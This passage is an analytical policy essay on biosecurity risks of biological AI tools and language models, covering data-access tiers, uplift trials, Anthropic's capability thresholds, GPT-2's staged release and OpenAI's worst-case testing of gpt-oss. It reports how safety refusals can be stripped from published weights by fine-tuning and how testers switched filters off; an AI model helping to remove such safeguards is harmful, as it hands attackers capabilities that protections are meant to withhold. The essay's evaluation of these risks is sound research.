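England's OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study health records in this way. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs a similar system for All of Us, a large health research programme. By December 2024, 1,038 institutions had signed agreements that made them responsible for their own users. This arrangement is close to the vouching system that Feldman and colleagues want for biological tools. Users must also complete training and pass an examination.

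Thousands of scientists put up with such rules in these systems, but that does not show that the rules suit training AI models. All of Us does not let researchers take a model out of the environment, and the National Academies think this may make it a poor example for biological training data. Existing environments also have not handled very large training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that running secure environments with enough computing power would be expensive, and want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

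If the weights have to stay inside the environment, other scientists can use the model only by working there too or through a hosted interface. The model would then have the same drawbacks as a Level 4 tool under managed access, including that sceptical outsiders would find it hard to test published claims. The environment also wouldn't stop some insiders, whom Chan and colleagues single out as a distinct risk because they can bypass verification and monitoring. A dishonest employee of the platform might need none of the permissions that the vaccine researcher had to collect.

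### Who classifies, and how a scientist can object

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the rules and revisit them regularly. The scientist in charge of a study would classify its data before collecting any, ideally using a simple tool provided by the board. An institutional or regional committee would then review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. The board itself would review the most worrying types of experiment. Scientists or committees that disagreed with a ruling could appeal to an independent body.

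The emphasis on deadlines and appeals comes from experience with genetic data. NIH committees can take months to decide who may see individual people's data, and scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary and are hard or impossible to challenge. The National Academies add that researchers disliked having only federal employees on the committee for dbGaP, NIH's database of human genetic studies.

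The rules would cover all scientists. Most earlier American rules on risky research bind only those who take government money, which leaves out much of the private sector. Bloomfield and colleagues also do not want NIH in charge, because an agency that funds research is not a neutral judge of its risks. But if Congress does not act quickly, they would accept a first version from NIH or a similar agency. That would probably be the fastest route, but the rules would start without two of the proposal's main principles, neutrality and coverage of all scientists.

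The tiers also need more precise wording. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", which they consider too vague to apply consistently, but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all use the same phrase. They describe the tiers as preliminary and want the board to replace such language with objective criteria, such as virus family, the traits an experiment measures and the quantity of data. Until then, two careful scientists could put the same dataset in different tiers, as two developers could with NTI's levels.

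### Why the rules would cover only new data

The proposal applies only to data that scientists have yet to produce. Nobody can recall data once they are on the open web, just as nobody can recall published weights. An attacker's chance of getting an equivalent, q in the earlier formula, is then close to 100%, and a restriction would inconvenience honest researchers without lowering q. For measurements not yet made, q may be close to zero for anyone who lacks the laboratory to make them.

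Exempting data that are already public makes the restriction easier to carry out and more likely to work, but it leaves a large gap. The viral genomes that Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data are the kind of data that belong in BDL-1, and they are public. The framework would not have stopped anyone from using them to restore the missing ability, even if it had been in force when Evo 2 came out. New genomes will be added every year, but restricting them under BDL-1 would probably deny little to anyone. The upper tiers matter more because the most worrying measurements are expensive and relatively few people can make them.

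Bloomfield and colleagues argue that these controls could allow developers to publish more models. Much of the worry about releasing a biological model's weights is that someone will train it further on hazardous data. If attackers cannot get the data, developers can publish the weights with less concern and fewer built-in safeguards. The controls would also encourage scientists to record their data in standard formats, which would help legitimate developers, who often struggle with inconsistent data.

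This is a good argument for general models that were not trained on the restricted data, but not for a model trained on BDL-4 data, which would have to stay inside the secure environment. Relying on data controls also makes the safety of each open release depend on the data staying secure for as long as the model remains useful. If a restricted dataset leaked five years later, every suitable model already released would immediately become more dangerous, and the developers could do nothing about it. A developer who relies on data controls when publishing weights should therefore consider how much harm would result if those controls failed.

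### Does a model need the dangerous data?

The scheme assumes that a model's abilities depend on the type of data it learned from. Results from Evo 2 and ESM3 partly support this. Both models did badly on viruses after their developers left out viral data, and Evo 2 improved when researchers put the data back. But Wei and colleagues found that Evo 2 had some of the ability even without the excluded data, and that what a model learns about one group of organisms can carry over to related groups. Restricting data on one group while leaving data on related groups open may therefore deny less than it appears to.

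These experiments mostly concern genome and protein sequences, which belong in BDL-1. The strictest tiers mainly cover functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a sequence does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such measurements are especially important for dangerous abilities, because cells and organisms are too complicated for a model to work out a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. This is plausible, and many biologists would probably agree, but the case for the top tiers rests more on that reasoning than on tests of models trained without functional data.

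The case for controlling functional data fails if models can learn enough from sequences alone. Chan and colleagues report that researchers used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Bloomfield and colleagues cite this as a case of a model relying on sequences without extra functional data, and say their framework would need revision if models can generalise well enough this way. However, the designs stayed close to known viruses, and Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. Righetti and colleagues also think it is unclear whether models need new data to become dangerous.

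The value of the upper tiers depends heavily on whether sequences alone are enough. Suppose that if functional data is needed, withholding it keeps the imaginary small group's chance at 0.1% instead of 0.4%, and that if sequences are enough, the chance is 0.4% either way. If the two cases are equally likely, the restriction lowers the group's chance by an average of 0.15 percentage points. That could justify a light restriction on a narrow set of data, but it would be a weak reason to restrict access to a large part of virology.

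Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by training otherwise identical models with and without a particular type of data and comparing their capabilities, roughly as Bloomfield and colleagues recommend. Attackers could learn from a full public report which data are worth looking for, so the board would need a way to handle the results confidentially. Researchers would also have to repeat the tests as models improve, because functional data that are necessary today might not be in a few years.

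### Whether other countries would follow

Bloomfield and colleagues say that the framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. A country that posts an equivalent dataset online can undo every other country's restrictions.

Data controls could still help if only the United States adopted them. American laboratories produce most of the data that would fall into the high tiers, according to the notes to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast by Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026). If so, an American rule would cover most of that data at first and give other governments a working example to copy. But the American share could shrink if strict rules pushed the research abroad.

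Bloomfield and colleagues expect countries to agree because none gains from the spread of dangerous abilities. But a country can share that interest and still prefer to leave the restrictions to others. A government with loose rules might attract scientists and investment while benefiting from everyone else's caution. One precedent the paper cites is the Human Genome Project, but the countries in it agreed to share data. Persuading governments to agree on what to withhold is probably harder, particularly when each suspects the others of keeping secret programmes.

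A state programme would be the hardest actor to stop, since it could run the experiments in its own laboratories and never publish the results. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 policy article, notes that state-controlled and proprietary datasets can give models abilities that outsiders cannot easily evaluate. Data controls are more promising against small and medium-sized groups, which may be able to train a model but cannot produce the measurements to train it on.

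### What would have happened during COVID-19

The most practical objection to the proposal concerns research done in early 2020. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that the rules might have put much of the early research on the new coronavirus in BDL-3 or even BDL-4. That research included studies that vaccine developers also needed, on how mutations affected the virus's ability to enter cells and escape antibodies.

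Scientists openly shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying the virus's structure and behaviour. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Even a short delay in sharing data at that stage could have slowed vaccines, tests and the forecasts that health authorities relied on.

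Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. If the exception had applied from the first days of January, it would have met most of the objection. But someone has to decide whether an outbreak is significant, and in early January nobody knew how far the virus would spread. The academic, who otherwise admires the proposal, doubts that an expert panel would even have convened in time, or could have decided quickly enough.

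The exception has two other weaknesses. First, it covers only the pathogen causing the outbreak, so data on its close relatives, which vaccine developers may also want, could stay restricted. Second, scientists can stop publishing new data when the outbreak ends, but everything they have already posted stays public, including measurements that would have been BDL-4 before the outbreak.

Better rules could reduce the delay. They could make data on a newly detected human virus open by default for a fixed period unless the board objected, so a slow board would delay the restriction rather than the research. The board could also approve vaccine developers and public health laboratories in advance and give them access to the secure environment on the first day. This would keep the most dangerous measurements off the internet, but it would exclude scientists nobody had thought to approve, and it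 is hard to know before an outbreak who will have useful ideas. The best compromise seems to be an open default for genomes and basic findings, with immediate access for approved laboratories to the few most hazardous datasets. The board would have to write this into the rules before the next outbreak, because there would be no time to meet once it began.

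## How much language models help, and whom

The evidence on how much biological tools would help an attacker is mostly expert judgement. For language models, researchers have tried to measure the help directly by giving people a task with and without a model and comparing how many succeed. These experiments estimate p − b, the uplift in the earlier formula.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, usually novices, and assign them at random to two groups. Both groups get the same task, time and equipment, but only one may use a language model. Without random assignment, able people might be more likely to choose the model, and the researchers would mistake their ability for the model's help. Judges who don't know each person's group decide who succeeded. The success rate with the model is an estimate of p, and the rate without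 it is an estimate of b.

Studies of how much language models help always use stand-in tasks, because researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon. Volunteers either do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills or write a plan for experts to grade. Written plans are much cheaper to test, but they don't show whether the volunteers could carry them out.

The control group is artificial too, because "internet only" can mean an internet without language models. In the largest laboratory trial so far, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked AI companies' websites and the AI-written summaries in search results. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post questions. A real attacker could ask a stranger for help or download an open-weight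 model. The trial therefore measures how much language models in general add to the internet, not how much one more release adds.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. One group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

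The five tasks together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, and chance could easily produce a difference this small.

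The models seem to have helped with some of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistically significant overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

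Participants' records suggest why the models didn't help more. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, and a novice may not be able to recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Two-fifths of the participants with models never uploaded a picture. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

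### What the null result rules out

Hong and colleagues' trial found no significant difference, but that does not show there is none. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the actual rates were so low that the trial lost much of its power to detect a difference. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models seriously hindering novices or more than doubling their success.

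The trial is more informative about p itself. Four of the 77 people succeeded, so the true success rate for people like these is very unlikely to exceed about 13%. That is far below the 40.4% in the plan, and below the 27% that a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted. Mid-2025 models did not make this work easy for a novice. Since uplift can't be larger than p, the models probably added less than 13 percentage points. But a few points would still be a serious increase for an attack that could kill many people.

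After seeing how few participants had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that access to the models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The pooled analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the models help at all, and a small probability that they multiply success by more than 2.62. It deserves less weight than the planned analysis because the researchers chose it afterwards, but it makes better use of the data.

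Small gains could compound over a long project. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of four independent steps, the chance of completing all four would rise almost fourfold. The imaginary small group in the earlier example gains about that much, going from 0.1% to 0.4%. But real steps are not independent, because a capable person tends to do well at all of them. Hong and colleagues estimated a multiplier of only 1.3 for the three core tasks together.

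The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants were given a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But they had only eight weeks, worked alone and were not allowed to study at home, limits that a determined actor would ignore. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill at using them keep improving.

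### RAND's earlier test of attack plans

Most earlier studies tested planning rather than laboratory work. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND asked teams of three researchers to play terrorists and similar groups. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack, with up to 80 hours of work per person. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Eight experts in biology or security then scored the plans for feasibility.

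The plans written with a model were not significantly more viable than those written without one. Mouton and colleagues concluded that those models could not usefully help plan a biological attack, and that their worrying answers mostly repeated information already on the internet.

The study had only four control teams, so it could have detected only a very large effect. Mouton and colleagues thought differences in the teams' skills and approaches probably mattered much more than access to a model. They also said they had not measured how far the models were from being useful. The result was reasonable evidence against alarm in early 2024, but it is weak evidence about models released three years later.

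### Agents compared with biologists

Newer tests often give the task to an agent, without a human assistant. *ABC-Bench*, by Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), compares eight models with biologists on three computer-based tasks related to assembling DNA. The biologists could program and had a doctorate or equivalent experience. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. Their mean scores, out of 1, were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20.

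Liu and colleagues report that all the models outperformed the median biologist on all three tasks. That claim can't apply to three of the models on one task, which they refused every time. At least one model achieved a perfect score on each of the two tasks with well-documented methods. Models did worst on the remaining task, which has no published method.

The biologists' scores are low partly because every task involved programming. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* acknowledges that the biologists fell furthest behind on programming and that their motivation varied. Only nine to 13 of them did each task. An attacker who could program well, or was willing to spend a month on the problem, might do much better. In a small laboratory check, a model wrote instructions for a robot that assembled harmless DNA correctly in all three attempts, with a person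 passing on error messages. This shows that the models' scores reflect some practical ability, at least for that task.

Results from ABC-Bench suggest that an agent could do certain jobs for someone who lacks the skill, but the person would still have to recognise which jobs need doing and do everything else. The benchmark does not measure uplift, because nobody compared people working with an agent to people without one. SecureBio says the results do not show that AI has definitively made biological weapons easier to develop.

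RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could use biological tools on someone's behalf. The Frontier Model Forum cited it in its warning about rebuilding restricted tools. The researchers first asked seven models which tool suits a given function, and many scored around 80%. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out which function the project needed.

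Lee and colleagues had agents operate two tools, one of them ESM3. The agents often succeeded, but most were not consistently correct, and their success depended on the protein. Many failures came from mishandling data. Giving an agent more biological detail did not reliably improve its work, so even a knowledgeable user may find it hard to predict what will help. The tasks were simple exercises, so they tested the first stage of using a tool, not whether an agent could design anything dangerous with it.

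In both studies, closed models from the leading developers often refused the riskier questions, whereas the two open-weight models in ABC-Bench rarely did. An attacker may therefore get more help from a slightly weaker open model that answers than from a stronger closed model that refuses. Hong and colleagues' trial could not measure this difference because they had switched off the closed models' filters.

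### Anthropic's two thresholds

Novices are the easiest to study, but they may not gain the most from language models. Anthropic separately assesses how much its models help less skilled and more skilled actors, and publishes the results in the system card that accompanies each new model.

A model crosses the first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. A model crosses CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

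In June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected users, together with a safeguarded public version called Fable 5. In the system card, Anthropic said it could not tell with full confidence whether Mythos 5 crossed the CB-1 threshold, but treated it as if it did. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, though less clearly than earlier models had. It also wrote that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

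These two judgements are compatible, because a model can help an expert team without replacing its most important member. Suppose a team with a good specialist has a 2% chance of success, and a model raises that to 4% by saving time and filling gaps in the team's knowledge. The team would still need its specialist, so the model would not cross CB-2. But its uplift would be two percentage points, which is the figure needed to calculate what a release adds.

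The wording of CB-2 has also changed. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic calls this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. It looks like more than that, because a model that can significantly uplift well-resourced actors would seem to meet the older wording, at least if those actors could not have done nearly as well without it.

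Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might cross CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant disease specialists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the work, which took the teams 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. No team did the exercise without the model, so this estimate is untested.

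Some evidence suggested that Mythos 5 would be of limited help. It rarely produced new ideas, presented plans that were too optimistic and sometimes carried on with a plan after noticing a flaw in it. In another trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether any of the model's biological designs would work.

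In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again assumes that the model has CB-1 capabilities and concludes that it does not cross the CB-2 threshold. Biologists who used Mythos 5.1 to develop attack scenarios gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the rating for help comparable to a world-leading specialist's. Anthropic also treats the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

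When Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better than the generalists, reversing the June result. Each exercise had only five or six teams, so neither ranking is strong evidence. The more reliable finding is that the graders could not consistently tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

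The largest gains may therefore go to trained people working outside their own speciality. They know enough to question a bad answer, which Hong and colleagues' novices often could not do, and they have more to learn than a world expert. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors. In June, Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5, a less capable model, similarly described the model's help as limited for people who lack the ability to develop such weapons and uncertain for those with existing expertise. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" of actors who can use knowledge they could not have discovered.

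All of this evidence comes from a company that set the thresholds, ran most of the tests and interprets the results. Outside experts graded some of the work, but the samples were very small. In a chemical weapons trial with Mythos 5, for example, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet.

The public version of Mythos 5 has safeguards, but Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that tried hard could have a significant chance of getting the model's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. That would make q considerable for a state even though the weights are private. Keeping the weights private should deny more to an organised group of trained people, who may gain a lot from the model and are less able to steal it.

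### Do current models already raise the risk?

RAND has also published a much more worried view. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments put too much trust in tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly learn only by doing or from a teacher. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance when questioned about recovering a live virus. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

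A year earlier, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, had reviewed the published research and found little support for such fears. One early study had reported that students with no scientific training could get worrying help from chatbots, but it had no control group. The studies that compared a model with the internet, including RAND's exercise and an OpenAI study with 100 participants, found no clear increase in risk. Peppin and colleagues also stressed that information is only one early requirement for an attack, which also takes materials, equipment, laboratory skill and successful release of the agent. Several of the 13 authors worked for companies that develop language models, although others came from universities and a research institute.

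Hong and colleagues' trial supports Peppin and colleagues on the main point, because models that did very well on written biology tests did not enable many novices to finish the laboratory work. It also weakens Brent and McKelvey's argument, because users may not be able to follow accurate guidance given in a conversation. But more than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which favours Brent and McKelvey, since the researchers had expected this task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Videos may pass on more of that knowledge than people assumed.

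The 2024 review by Peppin and colleagues is now out of date on skilled users. They judged that the available models posed no immediate risk, but they wrote before agents could match biologists on the tasks in ABC-Bench or generalists could match specialists in Anthropic's exercises. Their criticism of research methods still largely applies, because most of the newer studies are small and none follows the whole path from an idea to a working weapon, which they had asked researchers to examine.

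Even if Brent and McKelvey are right, it does not follow that withholding the next model would help. Meta had already published the weights of one of their three models, Llama 3.1 405B, so a new release would add only the help it gives beyond what Llama already provides.

### What nobody has measured

No published trial appears to have measured how much more a new model helps people than the best existing open-weight model does. Such a trial would give one group the internet and the existing model, and another group the internet and the new model. OpenAI compared test scores when it released its gpt-oss models, but test scores do not measure how much better a person would do with the new model.

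The main obstacle to detecting a difference between models is the number of participants required. Suppose 12% of novices succeed with the existing open model and 17% with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 600 people in each group, roughly eight times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Researchers could use fewer people if they chose an easier task or measured how far each person gets instead of who finishes, but the results would then show less directly whether anyone could complete the work.

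There also seems to be no randomised trial of trained biologists doing laboratory work with and without a language model. This gap is serious because they may gain the most. Nor has anyone tested whether a person with an agent and a biological tool can make something that works better than what they could make alone. Researchers could study both questions with harmless materials.

Any such trial will be somewhat out of date by the time it is published. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after newer models had come out. An open-weight model at least makes a stable control, because researchers can keep its weights and give the same model to a control group every year. They could then measure how much each new model adds to what an attacker can already download.

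## Does the reasoning hold for language model weights?

OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four steps during 2019 and held back the largest version for almost nine months. OpenAI gave misuse as its reason from the start, unlike Google DeepMind with AlphaFold 3, so GPT-2 is a more direct test of staging as a security measure.

### GPT-2's four stages

| Date in 2019 | Version released to everyone | What came with it |
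|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, for people building detectors |
| August | 774 million | A template agreement for sharing models with research partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for text written by GPT-2 |

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It therefore withheld the weights, training data and training code. OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild the model anyway, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do.

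By May, OpenAI listed "the likelihood and timing of future replication and publication by others" among its reasons for each decision. This is nearly a definition of q, the factor NTI's framework for biological tools leaves out. OpenAI released the second version partly because it thought many groups could already train an equally good model.

It was right about that. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a copy of the largest version. Later that month, the two master's students at Brown University published one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write that the two had never worked on language models before. They estimated that training took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied, and they reused much of the code from Grover, a similar model. Their copy predicted text about as well as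 the original on most of the datasets they tried. The public so had a substitute after six months, and the last two months or so of OpenAI's restriction probably denied very little to anyone.

A student in Munich also planned to publish a replica of GPT-2, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). During the staged release, OpenAI and its partners monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but none seemed to know enough to do it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues could not see what states or skilled criminals were doing. They concluded that staging mainly affected low- and mid-level attackers.

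OpenAI had better evidence about how much each step of the release added. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. Synced (2019) reported on 5 November that OpenAI gave the small final increase as one reason for releasing the full model.

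OpenAI could have learned most of this by sharing the model with research partners and publishing nothing. The Cornell team had access to the larger versions as a partner, and so did a group at the Middlebury Institute that found extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. The public stages added nine months of watching for misuse.

Watching for misuse works much less well for biological weapons. Suppose the first stage of a release raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to a terrible 5%. Nine months without an attack would be about 99% likely without the increase and 96% likely with it, so the developer would learn almost nothing from seeing no attack in that time. A developer can learn from early stages when misuse is common, visible and tolerable, as spam is, but otherwise it has to rely on tests.

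Staging also fails if somebody leaks the model. In 2022, Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for a while before publishing the weights. Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

### Where language models differ from biological tools

GPT-2 was cheap to copy and not very dangerous, but neither is true of today's leading models. Six differences between biological tools and language models determine whether the same reasoning applies to both.

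Most people who want a biological design tool are biologists, while people use language models for letters, software, homework and much else. Withholding a language model from everybody therefore gives up far more benefit, which weakens the case for doing so. But this breadth of use also makes hosting more attractive, because a provider can refuse the small fraction of requests that concern dangerous biology and serve everyone else normally. The host of a Level 4 pathogen model cannot do this, because nearly every request it gets concerns pathogens.

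Language models also demand less skill. They take requests in plain English and can explain their answers, so they can help people who could not frame a question for a protein model or judge its output. Such people have few other ways to get the same help. This strengthens the case for withholding, though less than it first appears, because very few novices in the laboratory trial finished the work even with the best models of the time. Running the largest open models also takes expensive computers, but that obstacle does not last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading ones within a year or less.

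Language models also have far more users, so small gains to many novices could add up to a large risk, which is another reason for caution. However, a large market also attracts competitors who produce substitutes.

The cost of rebuilding has changed most since 2019. GPT-2 cost about as much to train as a biological tool, at $50,000. A leading language model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so no terrorist group is going to train one, and the students' success is a poor guide to what withholding such a model would achieve. On this point, the case for withholding is much stronger for language models than for biological tools. But an attacker does not need to rebuild a model if a rival company publishes one. For leading language models, q therefore depends mostly on what a few companies decide to publish, whereas for biological tools it depends on how many groups have the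 skill and the data.

Developers may find it easier to separate out the hazardous ability in a language model than in a biological design tool. Evo 2's developers made their DNA model safer but gave up much of its usefulness for virology, whereas few users of a language model would miss its knowledge of viruses. If a developer could remove that knowledge permanently, the case for withholding the weights would be weaker, because the published model would lack the hazardous ability. The main way to attempt this is to filter the training data. Filtering is less promising for computer security, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it.

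Few biological tools have any safeguards, but developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests. Users can remove these refusals once the weights are published. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that users can undo current built-in protections within minutes. This strengthens the case against publishing weights, but not the case against hosting a model. A test of the model with its refusals intact is therefore poor evidence of the capabilities an attacker will have.

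Four of the six differences are reasons for more caution with language model weights than with a typical biological tool, but only when the model is more capable than any already published. A weaker model has just as many users and its refusals are just as fragile, but withholding it denies attackers nothing if they can download a better one.

### What OpenAI tested before publishing gpt-oss

When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it had to decide which kind of model it was releasing. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss.

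The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing who could not train such a model from scratch. They then played that role, using OpenAI's own training methods. The resulting version almost never refused unsafe requests, and its general capability was about the same as before. They also trained the model to be as good as possible at biology, gave it a web browser and compared it with other models.

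OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for these tests. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful counterfactual help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed this question and decided that gpt-oss did not reach High. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the same level.

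| Compared with | Result for the worst-case version of gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| o3, an OpenAI model available only through hosting | One point better on one of OpenAI's biology tests, worse on the others; about equal on tests by SecureBio |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model, with a browser | About 3 to 5 points better on SecureBio's tests |
| Three open models, on OpenAI's tests | The most capable in general, but often by very little; clearly better on one test |
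| Human experts | Still worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols |

The estimate of how much the release added differs by row. Compared with o3, the release seems to have added almost nothing. But Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper limit on what someone could get by evading its safeguards. Ordinary attackers could not count on getting that much, and OpenAI could repair or withdraw o3 at any time. A hosted o3 is therefore not a full substitute for a model on the attacker's own computer, even with equal scores.

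Existing open models are the better baseline for this decision, and gpt-oss added a little beyond them. But Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be dangerous and left the other open models as they were, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get from those models and overstated what gpt-oss added. When they compared gpt-oss without that training to the same models, most of its lead disappeared.

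The answer also depended on timing. Two of the rival open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its comparison included only DeepSeek's. The same release would have looked riskier a few months earlier, when its rivals were weaker. It would probably have looked riskier still compared with the internet alone, but nobody ran that comparison.

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss seems reasonable on this evidence. Its test was deliberately harsh, the model stayed below a fixed limit, and the increase over open models was small. The fixed limit matters because each open release, including gpt-oss, raises the baseline for the relative comparison and makes it easier for the next model to pass.

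The method depends on OpenAI's researchers being at least as good at this as any attacker. They probably were in August 2025, given their training methods and expert data. But an attacker may do better later with techniques that did not exist then, and OpenAI cannot take back the released weights.

### What a developer can do before and after publishing

AISI's guidance from the same summer takes a similar view about testing. It calls worst-case tests of a modified model a crucial step before any open-weight release. It also wants outside auditors to have full access to the model, since they cannot study modification by sending it questions. AISI thinks these audits and filtering the training data are two of the most important techniques. It acknowledges that its ratings are its researchers' best guesses and that no current method guarantees safety.

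Most of the other measures work better before publication than after. A developer can host the model first, watch how people use it, check who its customers are, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. It can ship content filters with the weights to protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but anyone can switch them off. It can also put hidden marks in the weights, which AISI compares to fingerprinting, to help investigators identify a copy after someone has misused it.

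If a published model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can stop further downloads and release a safer replacement to make the old one obsolete. Ordinary users would probably switch if the replacement were better, but an attacker who wanted the dangerous ability would have good reason to keep the old model.

### Who publishes weights now

Meta was for years the best-known Western advocate of open weights. It has stepped back from that role, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, which describes the French company Mistral as largely alone among Western companies in championing open models. Western companies still publish weights, though. Google DeepMind, for instance, develops the open Gemma models alongside its closed ones.

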